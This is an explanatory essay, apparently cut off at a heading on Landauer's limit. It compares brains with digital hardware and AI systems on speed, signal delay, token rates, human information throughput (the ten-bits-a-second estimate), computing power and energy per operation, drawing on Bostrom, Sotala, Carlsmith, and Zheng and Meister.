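# Advantages of artificial minds over brains, and whether AI progress resembles evolution

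## What is being compared: brains, AI systems and natural selection

A digital mind is software that runs on digital hardware and does cognitive work, such as answering questions or writing programs. The term applies whether or not the system is conscious. People who expect digital minds to outpace human thought usually base this claim on two comparisons. They compare computer hardware and software with the brain on speed, size, running cost, and how easily each can be copied or changed. They also compare the development of AI with natural selection, the process that produced human intelligence, to judge how similar the two are.

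### Neurons and synapses

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the standard account of how the signals work. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and an axon, a long fibre that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms (sodium, potassium and chloride ions) different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage. When it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow through and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to its far ends.

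The end of the axon almost touches other cells at junctions called synapses. An arriving spike lets calcium into the end of the axon, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters into the gap. These bind to receptors on the next neuron and change its voltage, making it more or less likely to fire depending on the synapse. Modellers often represent the size and direction of this effect with one number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the past activity of the two neurons, among other things, and neuroscientists think such changes are a large part of how brains learn.

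In a simple model of the brain, the information lies mostly in which neurons fire, how often and when, since one spike looks much like another. But brains also signal through chemicals that diffuse widely, through direct electrical junctions between cells, and perhaps through cells that are not neurons. Nobody knows how much of this a machine would have to reproduce to do what a brain does. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote there was still no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. The experts he consulted disagreed about whether the burden of proof falls on those who would add biological detail to the simple model or on those who would leave it out.

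### Processors and memory

A processor consists of a very large number of transistors (electrical switches) in circuits that do arithmetic and logic. A regular electrical pulse, called a clock, keeps the circuits in step. At each tick, they take in new values and pass on results. The clock of a 2 GHz processor ticks two billion times a second. A processor's work is usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these it performs per second.

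A chip's memory is separate from the circuits that do arithmetic, so the chip has to keep fetching numbers and putting them back. In the brain, as the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone pointed out to Carlsmith, long-term memory and computing are in the same place, because the synapse that stores a weight also applies it. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online engineering guide *How To Scale Your Model*, lists how fast a chip moves data as one of three limits on any computation, along with how fast it does arithmetic and how much data it can hold.

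Clock speed matters most for serial computation, in which each step has to wait for the one before. The brain, whose neurons are slow but numerous, relies heavily on parallel computation, in which many steps can happen at the same time. So do the chips that run current AI systems. The TPU, Google's AI chip, contains 128-by-128 grids of multipliers that pass numbers from one to the next. *How to Think About TPUs*, the guide's next chapter, lists an older version (v4) as capable of 275 trillion FLOP/s but able to read only about 1.2 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. At two bytes per number, the chip can do about 450 operations in the time it takes to read one number, so a program that does fewer operations per number leaves the multipliers idle some of the time.

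### How developers make and run an AI system

A language model is a neural network that uses a long series of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. The adjustable numbers in the network are its parameters, or weights. They are loosely like synaptic weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them.

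Developers start the parameters at random values and let training adjust them, rather than setting them by hand. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a method called gradient descent changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the measured error. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant.

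Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a program, person or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output that scored well. The number of attempts can be very large. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, trained on about 4.9 million games against itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer, although more computation in pretraining still helps. A model with the same weights can therefore do better or worse on a problem depending on how much computation it uses to answer.

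When training ends, developers normally fix the parameters and load them onto as many machines as they need. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own conversation or job but the same parameters as every other instance. Training takes far more computation than a single use. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, roughly a billion times as much.

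A person, by contrast, learns and works with the same brain tissue, which serves only that person. "The AI system" can mean a single instance or all of them together, so anyone comparing it with "the brain" has to choose which meaning to use.

### Natural selection

Natural selection is the spread of inherited variants whose carriers leave more offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* traces the usual conditions of variation, inheritance and reproduction to the geneticist Richard Lewontin and later authors. For example, some wolves have longer legs than others, and cubs tend to have legs like their parents'. If long-legged wolves catch prey that others narrowly miss, and raise more cubs as a result, the next generation will have longer legs on average, and the process repeats.

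In natural selection, the variant itself must be responsible for the difference in how many offspring its carriers leave. Carriers may also leave more offspring by luck, and biologists call the resulting change drift. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, knowing only that variants reproduce at different rates is not enough to tell whether selection or drift is at work.

A little arithmetic shows how small differences add up. Suppose one animal in a hundred carries a variant, that carriers leave 10% more offspring than the rest, and that offspring simply inherit the variant from a parent. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. It reaches 1 to 1 after about 48 generations, and 99 to 1 after about 48 more. (Real populations are messier. Sexual inheritance complicates the sum, and in a small population luck can wipe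 out a useful variant while it is still rare.)

Natural selection works without a plan. A variant spreads because of its effect on reproduction in its carriers' current surroundings. Greater intelligence spread among human ancestors only to the extent that its benefits to reproduction outweighed the burden of growing and feeding a larger brain. Natural selection still produced human brains without foresight, and some people take that as evidence that engineers can build something comparable.

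### Where the list of machine advantages comes from

Two texts from before the present generation of AI systems set out most of the advantages that people still cite. The earlier one, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012), surveys two kinds of digital mind: artificial general intelligence, which engineers might build on any principles that work, and uploads, which are hypothetical human minds moved into software. Sotala defines an advantage as anything that may lead digital minds to accumulate more "optimization power" than humans. This power is a general ability to achieve goals, and it includes allies and resources.

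Sotala sorts the advantages into four categories:

- **Hardware:** more serial power, more parallel power and more memory than a brain has.
- **Self-improvement:** better algorithms, new mental modules (parts that specialise in one kind of information) and motivation that its owner can modify.
- **Co-operation:** copying, common goals without self-interest, clearer and faster communication, and the transfer of skills from one mind to another.
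- **Human handicaps:** the faults of human reasoning that a digital mind might lack.

The last category is more about people than machines. When people are asked how much a company will have grown in five years, they tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far, without noticing the switch. Sotala also includes the habit of modelling every other mind as human and the tendency to believe what is socially useful. He says the hardware advantages depend on hardware continuing to improve, copying depends on having enough machines to run the copies, and nearly all the other advantages on his list depend on minds being reasonably easy to modify.

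The better-known list comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It has ten items, five on hardware and five on software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage in full.

| Kind | Bostrom's item | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Speed of computational elements | Processor circuits take a step far more often than neurons fire. |
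| Hardware | Internal communication speed | Signals cross a machine much faster than they cross a brain. |
| Hardware | Number of computational elements | Skull size and energy supply limit a brain; a computer can fill a warehouse or more. |
| Hardware | Storage capacity | A machine can have a larger working memory and a larger long-term memory. |
| Hardware | Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Transistors err less than neurons and do not tire, and a machine can have millions of sensors. |
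| Software | Editability | Experimenters can change software more easily than living tissue. |
| Software | Duplicability | Software allows any number of exact copies, up to the limit of the hardware. |
| Software | Goal coordination | A group of copies can share a single goal. |
| Software | Memory sharing | Digital minds can gain memories and skills by exchanging data files. |
| Software | New modules, modalities and algorithms | Designers can add special machinery for programming or engineering, as brains have for vision. |

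The two lists overlap only partly. Bostrom's has no heading for human handicaps, and Sotala's has none for signal speed inside a single mind. Both include mental fatigue, but Bostrom puts it under hardware reliability, while Sotala treats it as a problem of motivation that a digital mind might edit away. Not every item applies to every digital mind. Bostrom says that the first software emulations of human brains could not easily swap memories, because swapping requires a common format.

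One commentator on the 2012 survey, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), thought the advantages made a reasonably powerful case for machine superiority. But he objected that anyone who predicts runaway self-improvement or human doom must also show that these advantages are the kind that would lead to it.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, a definition that goes back at least to his *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any present system, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence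 is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do intellectual work that other animals cannot.

The forms of superintelligence differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, the tasks each is good at as it stands. He thinks their indirect reach is the same, because any of them could eventually build the others. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, uses an internet search to illustrate the difference between speed and numbers. Someone who runs at ten times normal speed finds a fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. Extra people help only where the task splits into parts, and communication between the parts adds overhead. The guide concludes that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at nearly anything. A possible exception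 is that groups often bring together different knowledge and approaches, but the guide doubts that this advantage is specific to groups, since a single fast system could vary its approach over time.

### Components, systems and tasks

Claims that machines have an advantage over brains can concern components, whole systems or tasks. Component claims compare parts, such as a transistor with a neuron or a wire with an axon. System claims compare a trained model running on its hardware with a person. Task claims compare how well each does a particular piece of work to a stated standard, using a given amount of money, energy or time. Forecasts of how machines will affect science or jobs need task comparisons, but many of the most quotable numbers are about components.

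A worked problem in *How to Think About TPUs* shows how poorly component speed predicts system speed. Suppose 32 of the v4 chips run a model with 200 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each chip holds 12.5 billion bytes and needs about 10 milliseconds to read them from memory. In ordinary generation the chips must read all the parameters again for every token, which is most of a word, so the model can write at most about 100 tokens a second to any one user. In the 10 milliseconds needed for one token, a 2 GHz processor goes through 20 million clock cycles, while a neuron at Bostrom's peak rate of 200 spikes a second fires twice. The model therefore takes as long to produce a token as the neuron takes to fire twice, even though the processor is ten million times faster than the neuron.

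Whether a model answers a question faster than a person depends on how many tokens of written working it needs. If a person takes twenty seconds, a model that needs 200 tokens is faster, at two seconds, but one that needs 6,000 is slower, at a minute or more. Serving many users at once lowers the cost per user but doesn't shorten this wait. Each token takes ten milliseconds, but its arithmetic occupies the chips for less than a twentieth of a millisecond, so an operator can serve perhaps two hundred users from the same pass through memory and divide the cost among them.

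## Comparing the speed of thought

Bostrom begins his argument that machines can think faster than brains by comparing the speeds of their parts. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the clock of a 2 GHz processor ticks ten million times as fast. Axons carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while signals between computer parts can travel at close to the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second. Firing rate limits how many steps a brain can take one after another in a given time, and signal speed limits how large a mind can be before communication between its parts becomes too slow. A language model's speed advantage over a person in writing text is far smaller than either ratio.

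### The hundred-step limit

A neuron that fires 200 times a second fires once every 5 milliseconds. If each step of a computation must wait for a neuron to fire, half a second allows at most 100 sequential steps. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom concludes that anything a brain does in under a second can't involve many more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen.

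Computer scientists were using this argument in the 1980s. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, Feldman (1986) observed that human reactions in a wide range of tasks take a few hundred milliseconds, about 100 times as long as a single neuron takes to switch. He used this "100-step rule" to reject the idea that the brain works like a conventional computer, in which a processor fetches stored instructions and carries them out in order. Such a machine built from neurons would be too slow by many orders of magnitude. The brain must instead use a great many neurons at once, and the connections between them must hold knowledge in a form the brain can use directly.

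The figure of 100 is rough. Few neurons fire anywhere near 200 times a second for long, and Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the average rate in the mammalian cortex at a few spikes a second. But a neuron can respond to its input faster than its average firing rate suggests. A single optic nerve fibre can signal the arrival of the feature it responds to with a precision of about 1 millisecond. Half a second holds 500 steps if each takes 1 millisecond, or 50 if each takes 10. Either way, a quick human judgement is a short computation spread over a huge number of neurons.

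The limit applies only to what people do quickly. Someone who works on a proof for an hour has time for 720,000 five-millisecond steps and can write down intermediate results. A 2 GHz processor completes 720,000 clock cycles in about a third of a millisecond.

For some tasks, the full ratio, or more, does carry over. If a calculation takes a billion additions, each needing the result of the one before, a processor that does one addition per tick finishes in half a second, while a person doing one per second needs about 32 years. Bostrom notes that many of the most important algorithms in computing are hard to split into parallel parts, and he expects that a mind with both brain-like pattern recognition and fast serial processing could do many cognitive tasks far more efficiently. A language model that can write and run programs already has some of this advantage because it can use ordinary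 software for the long calculation, though the model itself chooses what to write at a very different speed.

### Signal delay and the size of a mind

Bostrom also asks how large a system can be if any two of its parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. Each signal then has 5 milliseconds to arrive. In that time, the fastest axon carries a signal 120 m/s × 0.005 s = 0.6 metres. A sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres, roughly 80 times that of a human brain.

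For electronics, a signal speed of 300 million metres a second gives a sphere 1,500 kilometres across, with a volume of 1.8×10¹⁸ cubic metres. Bostrom's figure is 6.1×10¹⁷, about a third of that, because he assumed a lower signal speed. Signals in optical fibres and electrical cables travel at about 0.6 to 0.8 of the speed of light, and Bostrom explains in an endnote that he used 0.7. At that speed the sphere is 1,050 kilometres across, about the size of a dwarf planet, and its volume matches his figure. The same assumption makes electronic signals 1.75 million times as fast as the fastest axon, which fits the "about two million" in *Superintelligence 5*.

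The figure for brains is a best case. An axon's signal speed depends on its thickness and whether it has an insulating sheath, and delays within the brain and spinal cord range from under a millisecond to about 100 milliseconds. Axons have to carry signals at 30 metres a second for a message to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide and a reply to return within a total of 10 milliseconds.

In the dwarf planet example, Bostrom holds the delay at 10 milliseconds for both systems, so the example does not describe a giant mind that also thinks millions of times faster than a person. A neuron fires at most twice in 10 milliseconds, while a 2 GHz processor goes through 20 million clock cycles. Sandberg notes more generally, in an analysis of planet-sized computers, that the faster a system runs, the longer its internal delays seem from the inside.

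Suppose instead that the machine's parts must be able to exchange messages in as few of their own steps as the parts of the brain in Bostrom's example. A message and its reply then have to take no more than two clock ticks, or 1 nanosecond. At 0.7 of light speed, a signal travels 21 centimetres in that time, so the machine can be only about 10 centimetres across, smaller than a human brain. It has to be this small because its steps are ten million times faster than the brain's, but its signals are only 1.75 million times faster.

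*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (2015) considers the opposite extreme, a very large machine. Light takes 0.04 seconds to cross a system with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, so the whole system can synchronise only 25 times a second, even though each part may run much faster. Designers therefore have to trade size against the speed of coordination, though a very large machine can still be useful if its parts work mostly separately and communicate rarely.

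### How fast a language model writes

Multiplying human thinking speed by the ratio of clock rates is probably the most common error. The result is wrong because a language model has to do many steps in sequence to produce each token. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives from the layer below, so it cannot start until that layer has finished. The model then needs the finished token as input for the next one, so it has to run through all the layers again.

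When a model writes for a single user, the time needed to read its parameters from memory often sets the pace, as it did for the 32 TPU chips. The ceiling follows from memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read from memory in a second:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token, which in some designs are only a fraction of the total. If a model has 49 billion active parameters, stored at one byte each, and the chip reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, reading them all once takes 14.6 milliseconds. The model can therefore produce at most about 68 tokens a second.

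The recommended rate for narrating a presentation is 160 words a minute, or about 3.6 tokens a second. A fast typist produces about 2.7 tokens a second. The model in the example writes about 19 times as fast as the narrator speaks and 25 times as fast as the typist types.

If this model has 100 layers, each takes about 0.15 milliseconds. That is 34 times faster than a neuron's 5 milliseconds, but it is still nearly 300,000 ticks of a 2 GHz clock. The hardware uses those ticks to move and multiply 490 million parameters per layer. Billions of other neurons can also be active during one neuron's 5 milliseconds, so comparing one tick with one spike leaves out how much each system does in parallel.

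The 68 tokens a second are a ceiling for one arrangement of hardware, and engineers have several ways to change it:

- **Smaller numbers.** Storing each parameter in half a byte doubles the ceiling to about 137 tokens a second, at some risk to the quality of the answers.
- **More chips.** If eight chips each hold an eighth of every layer, they can read the parameters eight times as fast, for a ceiling of about 547 tokens a second. The chips then have to exchange results within each layer, which takes time.
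- **Faster memory.** Some specialised chips keep parameters in memory on the processor itself. This memory is much faster to read but holds much less, so a large model needs many chips.
- **Drafting.** A small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together in one pass. When the guesses are good, the large model reads its parameters once for several tokens.

Adding processors gives smaller and smaller gains in speed. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula from 1967 for the speed-up that n processors give over one. If a fraction f of the work can be done in parallel, the speed-up is 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n). With 95% of the work parallel, eight processors give a speed-up of 5.9 and a thousand give 19.6, and the speed-up can never exceed 20. Sotala also cites a reply by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that people usually use extra processors to take on larger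 problems, where the parallel part is larger. On this view, more hardware might let a digital mind consider more things at once, somewhat like a larger working memory, though it may not make the mind answer any sooner.

These models read much faster than they write. When a user submits a long document, all the tokens already exist, so the model can process many of them in parallel, fetching each parameter once and using it many times. Its speed is then limited mostly by arithmetic. At two operations per active parameter (a multiplication and an addition), the example model needs about 10¹¹ FLOP per token. On a chip running at a full 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it could read about 10,000 tokens a second. Zheng and Meister put human reading at 28 to 45 characters a second, or roughly 7 to 12 tokens. So the same model on similar hardware may write about 20 times faster than a person and read about a thousand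 times faster.

A measured speed of thousands of tokens a second may be the total for all the users a machine serves at once, which is a poor guide to how long any one of them waits. It may also include input tokens. The relevant numbers for comparing a model with one person are the delay before the first token and the rate at which a single user receives the rest.

### The estimate of ten bits a second

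All of these figures compare machines with human speech, typing or reading, so they would overstate the machine's advantage if people could think much faster than they talk. Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that people can't. They estimate that nearly every kind of human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, whether or not it involves much movement.

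A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. To measure how much information a person's actions carry, Zheng and Meister start with entropy, which is the uncertainty about what the person will do next:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here A is the set of possible actions and p(a) is the probability of action a. The total depends on how finely an observer divides up the actions, since a keystroke that takes 91 milliseconds could count as different from one that takes 92. Giving the person a definite task solves this problem, because variation that doesn't affect the task counts as noise. Subtracting the entropy of the noise from the total leaves the information rate. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), which discusses the estimate in connection with brain implants, also explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while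 pressing the same key harder doesn't count.

An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. An interview in The Transmitter gives a simpler explanation: in the next second the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters, and picking one of them takes about 10 yes-or-no choices.

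Some of their other estimates come from competitions and laboratory experiments.

| Activity | How the estimate works | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits recalled after 5 minutes of study | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | Reaction time as the number of lights grows | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 keystrokes a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
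| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second, 1 bit each | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | Information per syllable times speaking rate | 39 |
| Recognising objects | Tests lasting half a second | 30–50 |

The Rubik's Cube is the best evidence that slow fingers aren't the cause of human slowness. During inspection, competitors look at the cube without turning it, and this takes them about as long as solving it. If movement were the bottleneck, inspection should be much shorter.

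The values in the table differ by a factor of ten, so 10 bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some of the values are also uncertain. Zheng and Meister say the true rate for speech is lower than their figure, which still includes much of the redundancy of language. They report about 7 bits a second for the video game Tetris, but the numbers they give (36 possible placements and three to four pieces a second) imply 16 to 21. These uncertainties are small compared with the contrast they want to explain. The 6 million colour-sensing cells in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, around a hundred million times the rate for the whole person. Even a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second.

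### Objections to the estimate

Zheng and Meister argue that the sharp, detailed picture people seem to get from a glance at a room is an illusion, though it makes many feel that they take in far more than 10 bits a second. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and people who close their eyes can report little of what was in front of them. They are also sceptical about photographic memory, since anyone who had it would win every memory contest. They consider an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. Even if he placed 1,000 buildings correctly, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air, he would have taken in only about 4 bits a second.

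A harder objection is that the findings leave out what the body does without attention. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told the New York Times that the findings on conscious tasks were "airtight". But he thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in high data rates, calculates that describing the positions of 14 joints, with 10 possible positions each, 10 times a second, takes about 465 bits a second.

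That sum overstates the rate because it treats every joint as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier, while real posture is highly predictable. Zheng and Meister can also point to experiments in which people moved their forearms quickly between targets and reached only 10 to 12 bits a second. Their direct reply on unconscious processing is weaker. It concerns how much a developing visual system learns from the scenes around it (about 2 bits, they calculate, for kittens raised among vertical stripes), which has little to do with keeping one's balance on rough ground. Sauerbrei's objection therefore matters for comparing people with robots, but much less for comparing them with systems that write text or programs.

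The estimate works poorly for those systems because it measures the information in the result, not the work behind it. A chess player who thinks for five minutes and then chooses one of 30 legal moves has produced about 5 bits, or less than 0.02 bits a second, but that doesn't mean the player was thinking more slowly than a typist. The language model in the example gets about 250 bits a second by the typist's method, since a token is nearly four characters long, but this only restates that it writes 25 times as fast as the typist.

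The estimate does support the claim that people do conscious work mostly one task at a time. When two tasks compete, people have to delay one. Chess grandmasters examine lines of play one by one, though examining several at once would be a great advantage. Zheng and Meister know of no convincing explanation for why the front part of the human cortex, which alone has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies, can't pursue several tasks at once. They predict that people with a direct link from brain to computer would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, no faster than over a telephone. If they are right, a better interface won't do much to close the gap in speed between people and machines.

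### Tokens and thoughts

A model producing 68 tokens a second generates text 19 times as fast as someone speaking, but it does not necessarily think 19 times as fast, because a token is a piece of text rather than a unit of thought. One token may complete a common word while another determines the method of a proof, and the model makes a full pass through its layers for each. A person may see the answer to a familiar problem without putting any steps into words, while a model may write thousands of tokens of working on the same problem. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so two models with the same token rate may write at different speeds.

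Whether the model finishes a task before a person does depends on how many tokens it needs. At 68 tokens a second, it could write about 245,000 tokens in an hour, so it finishes an hour of human work sooner only if it needs fewer tokens than that. Time spent waiting for programs, experiments or people adds to the total, and generating tokens faster doesn't shorten it.

Even a small advantage in speed can matter if it lasts. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10% faster than another gains more than a month of extra thinking time each year. His example assumes that the two minds have equal skills and resources, so the faster mind gets the full benefit of the extra month only if it uses its time as well as the slower one does.

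## Comparing computing power, memory and energy use

A figure for the brain's computing power in FLOP/s is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the same work. These estimates range from about 10¹² FLOP/s to 10²¹ and beyond. Comparisons of energy efficiency are also uncertain, because they divide the brain's 20 watts by one of these estimates to get its energy per operation.

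### Scaling up from the retina

One way to get a figure is to find a piece of nervous tissue whose job computers can already do, and multiply. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, chose the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye that does the first processing of an image. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each reporting differences in brightness in one small patch of the image. Moravec, a roboticist, put the work of making one such detection in a robot vision program at about 100 computer instructions. The retina makes a million detections about ten times a second:

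10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the human brain's computing power against chess. By that estimate, chess machines reached world-champion level with about a thirtieth of the brain's power. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion at the time, could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, and took this as support for the estimate. This support is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one three-hundredth might have sounded just as plausible.

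Both steps of the retina estimate are open to doubt. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates motion, adapts to the level of light and suppresses vision while the eyes jump. Carlsmith estimated that two neural networks trained to predict the retina's outgoing spikes need 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s per fibre, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for one retina. Moravec had allowed 1,000 instructions per second per fibre. The multiplier is also uncertain, because the brain exceeds the retina by different factors on different measures.

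| Scale up by | Factor | Brain, from Moravec's retina figure | Brain, from the neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³–10⁴ | 10¹²–10¹³ | 10¹⁶–10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4×10³ | 4×10¹² | 4×10¹⁶–4×10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4×10³–10⁵ | 4×10¹²–10¹⁴ | 4×10¹⁶–10¹⁹ |
| Synapses | 10⁵–10⁶ | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸–10²⁰ |

Moravec preferred mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg preferred to count neurons because the retina and brain differ in tissue structure.

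Carlsmith treats the high figures as weak evidence. The researchers chose the size of their networks, and nobody has shown that smaller ones would fail. An ordinary image classifier can detect the edges in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and name the object, using about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. One of the retina networks would need twice as much computation to predict the responses of 2,500 cells to a black-and-white picture of 50 by 50 pixels.

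### Counting synapses and spikes

Most estimates start from the brain's parts instead. They multiply three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synaptic weight to the voltage of the next neuron, which takes one addition, or 1 FLOP. He allows up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover complications, such as a spike's effect rising and fading over some milliseconds. The low end is 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high end is 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Separate allowances for learning and for determining when each neuron fires fall within the same range.

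Firing rate explains much of the disagreement among estimates of this type. Bostrom's 1998 estimate assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 spikes a second and 5 bits per spike, which gives about 10¹⁷ operations a second. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same calculation gives between 2.5×10¹⁴ and 2.5×10¹⁵. Carlsmith supports his lower rates with a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. However, the few spikes a second that Zheng and Meister report would make his estimate several times higher, and he accepts that 10 a second is possible.

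Carlsmith's sum depends more on a less visible assumption, that a synapse needs no computation while no spike arrives. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. The total also depends on the model of the neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard set of equations for a neuron's voltage, needs about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. If every neuron needed its own neural network, like the one researchers trained to imitate a very detailed simulation of a single cortical cell, the total would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

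The AI researcher Tim Dettmers also arrives at 10²¹ FLOP/s, by counting computations that may occur in dendrites, and concludes that human-level computing is out of reach this century. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a reply to him, leaves the question open. A commenter there objects that Dettmers assumes software cannot take shortcuts where evolution used brute force.

Counting parts can greatly overestimate computing power, as an example from Carlsmith shows. Suppose someone who didn't understand computers tried to rate a V100, an AI chip from 2017, by allowing one FLOP for each of its 2×10¹⁰ transistors at each of its 10⁹ clock ticks a second. The answer would be 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip does about 10¹⁴. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because it takes thousands of transistors to do one useful operation. Similarly, the brain may use large groups of neurons to represent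 one quantity because single cells are unreliable. A simple model can also give too low an estimate if it leaves out something that the brain needs.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance on its tasks, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. He compares estimating how much computing power would be enough to asking how many bricks would do the same job as a steel bridge. Some number of bricks would suffice, but another design might need far fewer, and no number of bricks is equivalent to the steel.

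### Energy per operation

If a 20-watt brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it uses 2×10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. A chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 700 watts uses 7×10⁻¹³ joules per operation, 35 times as much. This ratio could be much higher or lower within Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain's computing power.

| Assumed FLOP/s of the brain | Brain's energy per operation | The 700-watt chip by comparison |
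|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2×10⁻¹² J | about 3 times better |
| 10¹⁵ | 2×10⁻¹⁴ J | 35 times worse |
| 10¹⁷ | 2×10⁻¹⁶ J | 3,500 times worse |

Dividing a newer chip's power by its rate gives its energy per operation. If a chip did 5×10¹⁵ operations a second on 1,400 watts, each would take 2.8×10⁻¹³ joules, and estimates of its efficiency relative to the brain would range from 7 times better to 1,400 times worse. A maker's data sheet usually lists several rates. Halving the bits per number roughly doubles the rate, and some listed rates assume that many of the numbers are zero and can be skipped. Carlsmith thinks 8-bit numbers are precise enough for synapses, so the fairest match is the chip's 8-bit rate without skipping zeros. The power should include the chip's share of cooling and networking, and the rate should be what the chip achieves in use, which is below its peak.

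A better chip changes the ratio by a factor of two or three, but the brain's FLOP/s figure can change it by a factor of a hundred in either direction, so it makes sense to compare energy per task where possible. If the language model that writes 68 tokens a second for one user runs on the 700-watt chip, it uses about 10 joules per token. A fast typist, at 2.7 tokens a second, uses about 7 joules of brain energy per token, or 37 counting the whole body at about 100 watts. The model and the typist therefore use roughly similar amounts of energy per token, even though the chip uses 35 times as much energy per operation as the brain on the middle estimate. The model does far fewer operations per token, about 10¹¹ FLOP, compared with nearly 4×10¹⁴ for a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the time it takes to type one.

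If the chip serves fifty users in each pass through memory, its energy use falls to about 0.2 joules per token. The typist's tokens may be better, and the typist's brain is also seeing, balancing and listening for the telephone, but someone who pays for the text pays for those activities too.

### Landauer's limit

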